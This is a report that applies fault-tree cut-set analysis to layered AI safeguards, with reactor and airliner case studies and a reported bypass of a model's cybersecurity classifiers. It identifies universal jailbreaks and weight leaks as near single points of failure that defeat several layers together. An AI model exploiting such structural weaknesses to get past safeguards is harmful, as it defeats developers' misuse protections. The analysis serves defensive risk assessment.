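# Cut-Set Order and Single Points of Failure in Layered AI Safeguards

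## What a minimal cut set is and how its order is counted

A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that together cause some harm, but would not cause it if any one of them were removed. Its order is the number of failures in the combination. The term comes from fault tree analysis, a method engineers use to work out in advance how an accident could happen. It is relevant to artificial intelligence because companies that build large AI models protect them with several safeguards at once, an arrangement engineers call defense in depth, and counting the safeguards can overstate how many failures it would take to cause harm. With four safeguards, harm sometimes does require four failures, but in other cases one event can disable several safeguards together or bypass all of them.

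Bell Telephone Laboratories first used fault trees in 1962, in a safety study of the Minuteman missile's launch control system, according to Rausand's *Fault Tree Analysis* (2005). The nuclear industry adopted the method, and Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues explained it for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981). Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues revised that text for NASA in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002). Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues proposed adapting fault trees and other classical tools to advanced AI in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025).

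### From a tree to its cut sets

A fault tree works backwards from a precisely stated harm, called the top event. The analyst asks which immediate events would be necessary and sufficient to cause it, then what would cause those, and so on down to the basic events, which are failures or conditions that the analyst does not break down further. Gates join one level to the next. An OR gate's output occurs if any of its inputs occurs, and an AND gate's output occurs only if all of them do. Stamatelatos and colleagues insist on small steps. If no water comes out of a faucet, for example, the immediate cause is either that something has plugged the faucet or that no water is reaching it. The analyst has to consider these two causes before asking whether the water company has shut off the supply.

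Rausand gives a tree small enough to solve by hand. A fire-water system has two pumps, so one can do the job if the other breaks. One engine drives both pumps, and the water leaves through one valve. The top event is "no water from the fire-water system". It occurs if the valve fails OR if pump 1 AND pump 2 both give no water. A pump gives no water if it fails OR if the engine fails.

Analysts often find a fault tree's cut sets with a procedure that *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) presents as a growing table. The table begins with the top event in a single row. The analyst then replaces each gate with its inputs, keeping the inputs of an AND gate together in one row and putting the inputs of an OR gate in separate rows. When only basic events remain, every row is a cut set. The steps for the fire pumps are below, with a semicolon between rows and a plus sign between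 events in the same row.

| Step | Rows |
|---|---|
| Open the top OR gate | valve; neither pump delivers |
| Open the AND gate | valve; no water from pump 1 + no water from pump 2 |
| Open the OR gate under each pump | valve; pump 1 + pump 2; pump 1 + engine; engine + pump 2; engine + engine |
| Strike out what is redundant | valve; engine; pump 1 + pump 2 |

Most of the reduction happens in the last step. "Engine + engine" becomes "engine" because both terms are the same event. An engine failure is enough by itself to lose the water, so "pump 1 + engine" adds no new way to lose it, and the shorter set absorbs the longer one. Three minimal cut sets remain: {valve}, {engine} and {pump 1, pump 2}.

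A cut set with one event is a first-order cut set, or single point of failure. The nominal order comes from counting safeguards as if each failed independently, which gives two for the loss of both pumps. The actual order is the order of the smallest cut set once the tree includes shared causes and ways around the safeguards. For the loss of both pumps it is one, because they share an engine.

The mistake is easy to make even with a diagram to work from. In a standard classroom exercise, which Stamatelatos and colleagues work through, a pump fills a pressure tank and bursts it if it runs for more than 60 seconds. A pressure switch should stop the pump, and a timer should stop it if the switch does not. Both do so by cutting the current to one relay, K2, whose contacts keep the pump running. The tree reduces to five minimal cut sets. Two contain a single failure, either a defective tank or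 K2's contacts jamming shut. The other three are pairs, each combining a failed pressure switch with a failure elsewhere in the control circuit. With the handbook's assumed probabilities, K2 alone accounts for 86 percent of the chance of a burst and the tank for 14 percent, while each pair contributes less than 0.1 percent. Students' most common error is to jump straight from the burst tank to the pressure switch and so miss K2, through which both safeguards act.

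### Layers and shared causes

Defense in depth is usually pictured as a stack of Swiss cheese slices. Each slice is a safeguard with holes, and an accident happens only where the holes in every slice line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) contrasts this with a "unitary" approach, which would look for a single, extremely dependable safety technique. It prefers layers, arguing that no technique is dependable enough on its own. It also notes that OpenAI lists defense in depth among its core safety principles.

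If each layer misses an attack with some probability, and the layers fail independently, the chance that an attack gets past all of them is the product of those probabilities. Three such layers that each miss one attack in ten would together miss one in a thousand. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives this formula with the independence condition, after observing that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". But *SAGE* (2026), a proposed set of guardrails for generative AI, calls independence "an engineering aspiration, not a default fact", because layers that share training data, a base model, a list of forbidden topics or the same infrastructure tend to fail together. For the same reason, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which designs safeguards to keep AI systems within the law, spreads them over different mechanisms, models and organizations.

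A common-cause failure occurs when one event makes several safeguards fail together. Its effect is easy to underestimate. Stamatelatos and colleagues consider three redundant components, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If they fail independently, the probabilities multiply, and the chance of losing all three is one in a billion. If 1 percent of failures come from something that affects all three, such as a manufacturing flaw that inspection missed, the chance rises to 1 in 100,000, which is ten thousand times higher. Reliability engineers call this 1 percent share the beta factor. A fourth component from the same production line would hardly help. Analysts can account for the common cause by drawing it as its own event in the fault tree, which adds a first-order cut set alongside the third-order one.

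### The layers around a hosted AI model

A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, and users send it requests over the internet. Refusal training makes the model itself decline dangerous requests. Classifiers are separate, smaller AI systems. An input classifier reads the request, an output classifier reads the answer, and either can block what it judges dangerous. Account monitoring follows what a user does over days or weeks and can lead to a ban. The developer also tries to keep control of the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Classifiers, monitoring and bans are hosted safeguards, meaning they exist only on the developer's servers, so anybody with a copy of the weights can run the model without them.

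### An example with invented numbers

In this example, the top event is a completed harmful project that needs many answers from the model over several weeks. The failures of refusal training (R), the input classifier (I), the output classifier (O) and monitoring (M) each have a probability of 0.1 over the length of the project. All the numbers here are invented to be easy to multiply. If the four layers fail for separate reasons and nothing can bypass them, the only minimal cut set is {R, I, O, M}. Its order is four and its probability is 0.1⁴, or 0.0001.

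Next comes a universal jailbreak, U, which is one reusable technique that gets a model to answer a whole class of forbidden requests. Let its probability be 0.01, and let it defeat refusal training and both classifiers together. Each of those three layers now fails either for its own reason or because of U. With a plus sign for OR, and letters side by side for AND, the tree reads

(R + U)(I + U)(O + U)M

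Multiplying out the three brackets gives eight combinations: RIO and seven that contain U. One of those seven is U alone, which absorbs the other six. This leaves RIO + U, and multiplying by M gives RIOM + UM. The new minimal cut set, {U, M}, has order two and a probability of 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, ten times that of {R, I, O, M}, the set taken from the list of layers.

The model's weights can also leak. Suppose a leak, L, has a probability of 0.001. Whoever holds the leaked model bypasses both the classifiers and the monitoring, but the model still has its refusal training, so somebody must also remove the refusals, S. Nobody can stop a person who has the weights from altering them, so S has a probability near 1, and the set {L, S} has a probability of about 0.001.

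| Top event | Minimal cut set | Order | Probability | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed project | {R, I, O, M} | 4 | 0.0001 | 5% |
| Completed project | {U, M} | 2 | 0.001 | 48% |
| Completed project | {L, S} | 2 | 0.001 | 48% |
| One harmful answer | {R, I, O} | 3 | 0.001 | 8% |
| One harmful answer | {U} | 1 | 0.01 | 83% |
| One harmful answer | {L, S} | 2 | 0.001 | 8% |

The total for the project is about 0.0021, or twenty-one times the figure that the four layers gave by themselves, and the nominal set makes up slightly less than 5 percent of it. (Adding the sets together overstates the total a little, because the sum counts twice the cases in which two cut sets occur together. Jahanian shows that it is an upper bound. Here the exact figure is 0.002098, so the difference does not matter.)

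Which improvements are worth making depends on these proportions. Suppose the developer adds another classifier, which also misses one project in ten and which the same jailbreak also defeats. The nominal order rises from four to five and the nominal set becomes ten times less likely, but the total probability only falls from 0.0021 to 0.00201. Halving the failure rate of monitoring, without adding a layer, would lower it to 0.00155, because monitoring is the only hosted safeguard in the example that the jailbreak does not affect.

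The lower half of the table keeps the same safeguards and, for simplicity, the same numbers, but changes the top event to a single harmful answer. Monitoring that works over days or weeks comes too late to prevent that, so M drops out of the tree, leaving {U} as a first-order cut set with 83 percent of the total. The claim that no single bypass is enough, which is true of this system when the harm is the project, is false when the harm is a single answer. Order depends on both the system and the top event, so a claim about layers has no definite meaning without specifying the harm.

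The same thing happens with plumbing. Stamatelatos and colleagues build two fault trees for a water supply line that runs from a source through two components, such as valves, to a receiver. In the first tree, the top event is that no water arrives, which happens if either component blocks the flow or the source supplies none. In the second, the top event is that water arrives when it should not, which requires the source and both components to fail together. The same hardware therefore has three first-order cut sets in the first tree and one third-order cut set in the second.

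The set {L, S} is misleading in a different way. It has order two, the same as {U, M}, so both sets need two things to go wrong. But M is a safeguard that works nine times out of ten, whereas S is a step that an able holder of the weights will almost certainly take. Because the probability of S is close to 1, requiring it barely lowers the probability of the whole set. S therefore raises the set's order but adds almost no protection, and the leak is for practical purposes a single point of failure.

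Jahanian describes a similar case from reliability analysis, in which a gas pipe can explode if there is a leak, the isolation valve closes as it should, and a relief valve then fails to release the pressure that builds up behind it. Strictly, that cut set has three members. Because the isolation valve nearly always closes, some analysts leave it out and treat the set as a pair. In his example, this raises the calculated probability of an explosion only from 0.0025 to about 0.0026. A fair test for any member of a cut set is how often it would fail to occur. A member that nearly always occurs belongs in the description of the scenario and should not count as a barrier.

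Ranking dangers also requires their probabilities, because a lower-order cut set can be less likely than a higher-order one. Suppose the developer finds and closes jailbreaks so quickly that the probability of U falls from 0.01 to 0.0001. In the tree for a single harmful answer, {U} is still first-order, but the third-order set {R, I, O}, at 0.001, is now ten times as likely. Money spent hunting the last jailbreak might do more good if it went toward reducing the classifiers' ordinary error rates. Sets of equal order can differ even more in probability. In a safety system that Jahanian solves as an exercise, all seven minimal cut sets are pairs, and the most likely pair, two valves, is more than 100,000 times as likely as the least likely one.

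### Blocking sets

A blocking set is a minimal set of safeguards or conditions that stops every pathway to the harm, provided the defender maintains all of them. Reliability texts call it a minimal path set, and Stamatelatos and colleagues suggest "minimal prevention sets" as a plainer name. To find one from the same tree, the defender chooses at least one event from each minimal cut set and prevents it. For the fire pumps, each blocking set consists of the valve, the engine and one of the two pumps, so two working pumps are not enough if the engine fails.

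The harmful project has eight blocking sets. The shortest are {M, L}, where monitoring works and the weights don't leak, and {M, S}, where monitoring works and nobody can strip out the refusals. The other six don't rely on monitoring. Each requires the developer to prevent universal jailbreaks, to keep refusal training or one of the two classifiers working, and to prevent either L or S. Since S is close to certain, the developer cannot count on preventing it. That leaves four usable sets, all of which contain L. So in this example, however good the hosted safeguards are, they cannot block every route unless the developer also keeps the weights from leaking. For the single harmful answer, the usable sets are fewer and longer, and all contain both L and U, so the developer has to prevent both leaks and universal jailbreaks.

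Some security papers use "cut set" for what this report calls a blocking set. They borrow the term from network theory, where a cut is a set of links whose removal separates two points. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists eight "minimal cut sets" for an attack on a large group of AI agents, and six of them contain a single element. This would be alarming in a fault tree, but it is good news in that paper, because the defender can stop every route to the harm by cutting any one of those six elements. A reader who finds a cut set of order one should therefore first check whether it describes a failure that causes the harm or a defender's action that prevents it.

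### Order as a test of safety claims

The best argument for using order is that it requires no probabilities. Engineers have failure records for pumps and relays, but Touzet and colleagues point to a lack of historical data for AI. They also find that public attempts to estimate risk mostly measure what models can do and tend to leave out how one event's probability depends on another's. Analysts can still inspect the structure of a tree. They can check whether a single technique gets past refusal training and both classifiers without knowing whether its probability is 0.01 or 0.0001. If it does, the three layers are not three separate barriers against that technique.

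Drawing the tree also reveals shared causes. An analyst who honestly writes down why each layer might fail will find the same event under several gates, as the engine appears under both pumps. Rausand puts order first among the things to look at in a list of cut sets, but also warns analysts to look for large sets whose members depend on each other, because fewer independent failures may be enough to defeat the safeguards than the set's order suggests. The *CSA Tutorial* (2026) from EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry, has analysts check their cut sets for single points of failure that the tree should contain but doesn't.

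The five industries that Touzet and colleagues compared, which include nuclear power, aviation and submarine operations, use fixed requirements for unacceptable events and probabilistic estimates for everything else. A rule that no single failure may lead to a given disaster is a fixed requirement, and engineers can check it using cut-set order. It seems reasonable to ask AI developers to meet such a rule too, at least for the gravest harms, without waiting for better data.

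But a cut set's order does not indicate how likely it is to occur, and NASA's experience is a reason not to rely on order alone. Stamatelatos and colleagues write that an estimate early in the Apollo program put the chance of getting astronauts to the Moon and back so low that it discouraged NASA from using quantitative risk analysis. The agency relied on qualitative methods until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, when it came to see the value of quantifying fault trees.

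The count is also only as reliable as the tree, which contains only the faults that the analyst thought realistic and chose to include. *SAGE* proves formal results about layered guardrails but excludes theft of the weights and deception of authorized staff. These exclusions are a legitimate way to make a proof manageable, but they mean that a set like {L, S} cannot appear in the analysis, whatever the order of the remaining sets.

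The probabilities in a fault tree were designed for machinery, which breaks down at some rate without anyone trying to make it fail. A jailbreak is found by searching, so the chance of U depends on how many people are looking, how long they keep at it, and how soon the developer fixes what they find. A figure of 0.01 might be about right one month and badly wrong the next.

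## Reactors and aircraft: redundant systems lost to one cause

Designers of reactors and aircraft duplicate safety-critical equipment so that a backup still works when one unit fails. But in 1975 a fire at a nuclear plant in Alabama disabled every emergency cooling system of one reactor, and in 1989 a single engine failure disabled all three hydraulic systems of an airliner. The designers had counted on a cut-set order of two in the first case and three in the second, but the actual order was one in both.

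### The Browns Ferry fire

A reactor that has shut down still needs cooling, because its radioactive fuel keeps giving off heat. At the Tennessee Valley Authority's (TVA) Browns Ferry plant, the designers split each reactor's electrical equipment into two divisions, either of which could keep the reactor safe without the other. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviewed this design after a fire at the plant. According to its *Safety Evaluation by the Division of Operating Reactors* (1976), one division gave a reactor at least a core spray system with two pumps, a second system for removing residual heat, and enough relief valves to lower the pressure so that water could get in. For the top event "the reactor loses both divisions of emergency cooling", the designers counted on the cut set being {division I, division II}.

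Units 1 and 2 at Browns Ferry shared a control room, and the cables for both reactors spread out from a room beneath it. On March 22, 1975, workers were resealing a hole in the wall between this cable room and the Unit 1 reactor building after running new cables through it. They held a candle to a temporary seal to check for air leaks, according to the NRC's *Bulletin 75-04A* (1975). The seal was highly combustible and caught fire. Air pressure was slightly higher on the workers' side, so the draft carried the flames into the reactor building, where nobody noticed them until they had done significant damage. The fire burned for about seven and a half hours. It disabled all of Unit 1's emergency core cooling systems and many of Unit 2's, according to the NRC's *Before the Browns Ferry Fire* (2013).

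The worst of the damage was in an area of roughly 40 by 20 feet. TVA counted 1,611 damaged cables, including some it only assumed were damaged. The NRC found three reasons why a fire of that size had reached both divisions. The most important was the wiring of a set of indicator lamps, which were connected by cable to the control circuits of the boards that operated the reactor's valves. A resistor was supposed to isolate each lamp from its control circuit, so the designers assigned the lamp cables to neither division, and cables from both divisions' circuits ended up in the same trays. When their insulation burned away, short circuits in the lamp wiring cut off power to safety equipment in both divisions.

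The other two reasons were that metal conduits holding cables from both divisions ran close to trays full of flammable insulation, and that some cables shared a tray in breach of the plant's own criteria. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fire When Not Ready* reports that government inspectors had recorded concerns about the cable installations before the fire.

The cut set that occurred was {F}, where F is a fire at that wall. Like the isolation valve in Jahanian's gas pipe, the shared trays do not count as a barrier, because they were there every day the plant ran.

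The order would have been higher for a worse top event, such as damage to the reactor core, which did not occur. A loss of power makes the control rods shut the reactor down. The operators then opened relief valves and supplied water with a condensate booster pump and the control rod drive pump, neither of which belonged to the emergency cooling systems. The NRC concluded that adequate cooling had always been available.

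*The Fire at the Brown's Ferry Nuclear Power Station* (Comey, 1976), a critical account published by the environmental group Friends of the Earth, describes a narrower escape. The water in Unit 1 fell from its normal level of 200 inches above the core to 48 inches. At about 6 pm the operators lost the last four working relief valves, and the pressure rose too high for the booster pump to force water in. For nearly four hours, until the valves worked again, the control rod drive pump was the only source of water. An NRC reconstruction also includes the loss of the relief valves in the sequence from the fire to possible severe core damage. So {F} was a complete cut set for losing the emergency cooling, but damage to the core required more failures. Ordinary equipment that nobody had listed as a safeguard helped prevent that damage, so a count of layers can also leave out real barriers.

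TVA removed the lamp cables and coated exposed cables in critical areas with a fire retardant. It also moved 44 of the 90 conduits that ran alongside trays, and added smoke detectors and sprinklers. The NRC accepted these changes but acknowledged that a plant already built could not achieve complete physical independence.

TVA's review of its fire defenses found another shared cause of failure. The power cables for all of the plant's electric fire pumps ran through one tunnel, so a fire there could have disabled every pump. TVA agreed to add a diesel pump at another location with a separate water source. The diesel pump offered more protection than another electric pump would have, because it did not depend on the tunnel.

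### United Airlines Flight 232

The DC-10 airliner used three hydraulic systems to power its flight controls. Its designers counted on {H1, H2, H3}, with one event for each system, as the cut set for the top event "the crew loses all hydraulic control".

On July 19, 1989, a fan disk burst in the tail engine of a cruising DC-10, United Airlines Flight 232. The Federal Aviation Administration's *McDonnell Douglas D-10* describes what followed. All three hydraulic systems had parts in the tail, and debris from the engine damaged all of them. The crew saw the gauges for hydraulic pressure and quantity fall to zero. They could steer only by giving the two remaining engines different amounts of thrust, and the aircraft crashed while trying to land at Sioux City, Iowa. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the accident, reports in *United Airlines Flight 232 McDonnell Douglas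 DC-10-10* that 111 of the 296 people on board died. The cut set that occurred was {E}, where E is the bursting of the tail engine's fan disk.

Investigators traced E to a metallurgical defect that had started a fatigue crack in the disk, and to the failure of inspectors at United's engine overhaul facility to detect the crack. In its finding of probable cause, reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the NTSB emphasized the inspection failure and added that the debris exceeded the protection designed into the hydraulics. In *Case Study United Airlines 232*, Albright accepts that poor maintenance led to the engine failure but blames the way the FAA certified aircraft, arguing that an engine failure should never have disabled all three hydraulic systems.

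The disagreement affects the order of the cut set. An analyst who stops at the burst disk gets {E}, of order one, while one who goes a level deeper gets {defect, missed crack}, of order two. The aircraft is equally safe under either description. Orders can be compared between designs only if analysts stop at the same level of detail. Here the natural level is the one at which the three hydraulic systems were supposed to be separate, and at that level a single event disabled all of them.

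Each diagnosis also has its own remedy. Better inspection makes E less likely but leaves the order at one. McDonnell Douglas, which built the DC-10, also raised the order to two by adding a valve that closes off the tail section of the third hydraulic system when fluid is escaping, so that the crew keeps some control. With the valve in place, a burst disk could cause the loss of all hydraulic control only if the valve failed too. The modification didn't require a fourth hydraulic system, and the FAA made it mandatory in 1990.

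### Rules against single failures

US nuclear regulations have included a rule about cut-set order since 1971, when Appendix A of 10 CFR Part 50 set general design criteria for power reactors. Under the single-failure criterion, a safety system must still work after any one component has failed. The definition counts several failures that follow from one occurrence as a single failure, so read literally, it would cover a fire that disables two divisions. However, Browns Ferry's construction permit dated from 1966, and Collins, Levine and colleagues (1976), in *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire*, point out that much of what seemed evident after the fire had not been evident before it.

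In practice, engineers apply the criterion by assuming that one component has failed, checking that the rest can cope, and repeating this for each component. This finds an engine that drives two pumps, but not a design flaw in two identical pumps or a technician who miscalibrates both, because each step assumes that the other pump works. The introduction to Appendix A, as reproduced on CustomsMobile, lists "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" among the matters for which the regulators had not yet defined suitable requirements. The list also includes redundancy and diversity in fluid systems.

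Regulators have filled the gap one cause at a time. For fire, the NRC issued detailed rules in November 1980, as the NRC's *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975 Knowledge Management Digest* (2014) recounts. One set of the equipment needed for a safe shutdown has to stay free of fire damage, and the NRC gives three ways to ensure this:

- a barrier between the two sets that withstands fire for three hours;
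- 20 feet of separation, with automatic fire detection and suppression;
- a one-hour barrier, also with automatic detection and suppression.

Shared mistakes in software have proved harder to regulate. The NRC's *CCF Criteria Summary* (CCF means common-cause failure) counts a malfunction that affects several systems among the events a plant's design must handle, and calls for an analysis with conservative assumptions. It places a defect in a digital design that affects several systems outside those events and accepts a best-estimate analysis, which is a less demanding test, although the defect can defeat just as many systems.

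Aviation's equivalent, 14 CFR 25.1309, sets conditions on both cut-set order and probability. A catastrophic failure condition must not result from any single failure, and it must be extremely improbable, which *AC 25.1309-1* defines as less than one in a billion per flight hour. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) added the ban on single failures to the regulation itself. *Section 25.1709*, the rule for aircraft wiring, imposes the same two conditions. Each condition makes up for a weakness in the other, since two backups that each fail half the time would satisfy the condition on order, and an optimistic estimate might satisfy the one on probability.

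The 2024 revision also addresses unnoticed failures. If one of two safeguards has already failed unseen, one more failure completes the cut set, so a second-order set has in effect become first-order. The FAA calls this a "catastrophic single latent failure plus one", and Sofema Online's *Consideration Reference Notice of Proposed Change to FAA* says the agency proposed making manufacturers limit its likelihood. Browns Ferry had latent failures of this kind. Electricians had switched off the electrical trigger for the carbon dioxide system meant to smother fires in the cable room. Comey reports that when an engineer tried the manual crank instead, he found a metal plate left over from construction blocking it. The next day he checked the other cranks and found plates on almost all of them.

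The ban on single failures would not necessarily have saved Flight 232, because a separate regulation, 25.903, covers burst engine disks and requires designers only to minimize the hazard, not to rule out a catastrophe. To address common causes more generally, aircraft makers supplement the fault tree with three other analyses. They check each zone of the aircraft for systems that sit too close together, trace the path of particular outside events, such as a burst disk or a bird strike, through the structure, and look for errors in design, manufacture or maintenance that redundant parts might share. An inspection by zone could have found the lamp cables at Browns Ferry, and tracing the debris from a tail engine would have led to the DC-10's hydraulics.

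### The beta factor

Engineers can use the beta factor, the shared portion of a component's failures, to calculate how much protection redundancy loses to common causes. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* lists vibration, contamination and bad maintenance among the typical common causes. PTC's *Common Cause Analysis* shows the common cause entering the fault tree through an OR gate at each component, as the universal jailbreak did in the four-layer example.

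Suppose each of two units fails with probability Q = 0.01, and 10 percent of failures are shared, so β = 0.1. The common cause has probability βQ. Each unit fails for its own reasons with probability (1 − β)Q, and both do so with that probability squared. The chance of losing both units is then approximately

βQ + ((1 − β)Q)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.001081

or about 0.0011. If the units were independent it would be 0.01², or 0.0001. Sharing one failure in ten therefore makes the loss of both units about eleven times as likely, and the first-order cut set supplies more than 90 percent of the total. The table applies the same formula to other designs.

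| Design | Chance of total loss if independent | Chance with 10% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| One unit | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Two units | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
| Three units | 0.000001 | 0.00100 |
| Two units, each ten times as reliable | 0.000001 | 0.00010 |

When 10 percent of failures are shared, adding a third unit lowers the risk of losing every unit by only about 7 percent. If all failures were independent, it would cut that risk a hundredfold. Adding more identical units can't bring the risk below 0.001, the probability of the common cause. Halving the shared portion to 5 percent would lower the risk far more than a third unit does, reducing the chance of losing both units in a pair from 0.00108 to about 0.00059.

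The beta-factor model assumes that a common cause disables every component in a redundant group. The fire at Browns Ferry disabled all of Unit 1's emergency cooling but only part of Unit 2's. More detailed methods, such as the alpha-factor model, give separate probabilities for losing two components out of four, three out of four and so on. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* says the nuclear industry has developed formal guidance on such methods since 1975. All of these methods need failure records. A beta of 10 percent indicates that sharing is likely to matter, but someone still has to find what is shared, such as the lamp cables at Browns Ferry.

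### Sagan's argument against redundancy

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued that redundancy can be worse than useless. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the United States to post more guards at its nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan warned that more guards might produce less security, for three reasons. An added guard can introduce a failure that defeats the other guards. Guards may shirk, each assuming that another will notice an intruder. And people who feel well protected may take greater risks, which cancels the benefit of the protection.

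Insiders are an example of the first reason. Suppose each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance (an invented figure) of secretly working for thieves, and one such guard is enough to let them in. The chance that at least one guard is an insider is about 1 percent with ten guards and about 2 percent with twenty. More guards make it harder for outsiders to fight their way in, but each one also adds a first-order cut set to the tree. Whether the facility becomes safer depends on which danger was larger to begin with.

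In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan tested the three mechanisms in a computer simulation by adding more and more guards to a simplified security system. The results supported two of them, including the one about shared failures. The simulation shows that the reasoning is consistent, but a simplified model can't show how often real organizations have the problem.

Defenders of redundancy can reply that this is evidence against careless redundancy, not against diverse layers. Both accidents support them. Browns Ferry's divisions failed together because their cables ran together, and equipment of a different kind, installed for a different purpose, cooled Unit 1 during the fire. Afterward, TVA separated the cables and ordered a diesel pump, while McDonnell Douglas isolated part of one hydraulic system from the rest. Neither company gave up on backups.

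The reply is convincing for shared failures if the layers really are diverse. Designers cannot assume that they are, since Knight and Leveson found that even programs written separately tended to fail on the same inputs. The reply is weaker against Sagan's other two reasons. A guard can shirk because there is also an alarm system, and a manager can accept more risk because the safeguards are so varied. Diversity doesn't address either problem, and may make both worse by giving people better grounds for confidence.

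### What changes when somebody is attacking

Fires and broken disks damage whatever is in their way. The fire at Browns Ferry reached the trays that held cables from both divisions by chance. If the hole in the wall had been somewhere else, the fire might have burned out one division and spared the other. A saboteur with the wiring plans would have targeted those trays.

People who misuse AI models are in the saboteur's position, and this undermines the beta factor in particular. An engineer estimates beta from breakdowns that happened by chance, and a common cause may account for only one in ten of them. Attackers can discard methods that defeat only a single layer and keep one that defeats them all. The layers then fail together nearly every time the attackers use it, however rarely ordinary errors defeat every layer at once. It is therefore more useful to know whether such a method exists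 and how hard it is to find, since an attacker can choose the easiest route.

Attackers can also try again. If two layers fail together with probability 0.0011 and each attempt is independent of the others, an attacker who makes a thousand attempts has about a two in three chance of getting through at least once. If the layers were fully independent, the probability of both failing would be 0.0001, and the attacker's chance would still be nearly one in ten. A backup pump is needed only when the first pump breaks, so its designers can accept a failure rate that would be far too high against an attacker who keeps trying.

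Sagan's guards are a closer precedent for AI misuse than either accident, because they face opponents who can study them and choose when to act. Engineers may reasonably tolerate a first-order cut set if it is improbable enough, as they do with a burst pressure tank. This is much harder to justify when someone can cause the event on purpose.

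## Claude Fable 5: one reported bypass against several safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, with several safeguards to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon found a way past them for one kind of work. On June 12 the US government imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic switched it off for every customer until July 1. Nobody disputed that the bypass existed, but people disagreed about how much protection remained once someone had used it. A fault tree can make that question more precise.

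### The safeguards at release

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards from Mythos 5 and gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, its program for organizations that defend critical software. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5's safeguards have to keep the general public from using that ability.

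Anthropic gave Fable 5 refusal training and added classifiers that check both requests and answers. The classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a rival model on Fable 5's answers. Anthropic explained at the launch that when a classifier detects one of these subjects, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice. In early data, more than 95 percent of sessions never triggered this fallback.

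The cybersecurity classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of software exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as looking for vulnerabilities, which attackers and defenders both do. By design, they also block a band of requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this band the safety margin and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin frustrates honest users, but it means that a trick that gets a request just past the classifiers will usually yield something harmless.

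The fallback is not an independent layer because it depends entirely on the classifiers. If they miss a request, Fable 5 answers it and Opus 4.8 is not used. One event defeats both, so the fallback adds nothing to the order of a cut set. It does limit what a blocked user can still get, but an attacker who sees the notice learns at once that an attempt has failed. For requests about building competing AI models, by contrast, Anthropic chose to have Fable 5 give less effective help without telling the user, according to the company's own description, quoted in Willison (2026).

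Monitoring works after the fact. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, and uses it to look for new jailbreaks and for attacks spread over many requests. People outside the company can also report jailbreaks, which lets Anthropic retrain a classifier before a technique spreads. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a program for such reports on HackerOne, a platform where security researchers submit flaws. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that researchers still have no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies what they have found.

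### From the bypass to the return

Most public information about the Amazon researchers' technique comes from Anthropic. On the night of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The demonstration Anthropic had seen identified a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. On June 30 the company added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary of public reporting, gives a more alarming account, in which the method gave access to the model's unrestricted abilities, such as finding previously unknown vulnerabilities and writing working exploits.

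The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on June 12. It required a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Two days later, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

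On June 26 the department allowed a set of US organizations to use Mythos 5 again, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. Its main protection is the limit on who may use it, which the government could check name by name.

Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier to recognize the behavior in the Amazon report. The company says it succeeds against that specific technique over 99 percent of the time, but acknowledges that it also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. On June 30 the department withdrew the controls. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised in exchange to look for and address security risks itself, contribute to standards for later models, and tell the government about malicious use. The department reserved the right to bring the controls back (Baran, 2026, *U.S.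 Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Fable 5 returned on July 1. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users soon complained of tighter limits on coding and blocked answers to basic biology questions.

The 99 percent figure doesn't cover variations on the technique. Even for the technique itself, if each attempt had an independent 1 in 100 chance of getting through, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success in 69 attempts. Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. It would also keep records of the failed attempts for 30 days, so people monitoring them could notice someone who keeps trying.

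### Minor, narrow harmful and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer a request in the safety margin, or sometimes in the ambiguous area beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behavior, and Anthropic usually rates it low to moderate in severity because the attacker can do little else with it. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviors.

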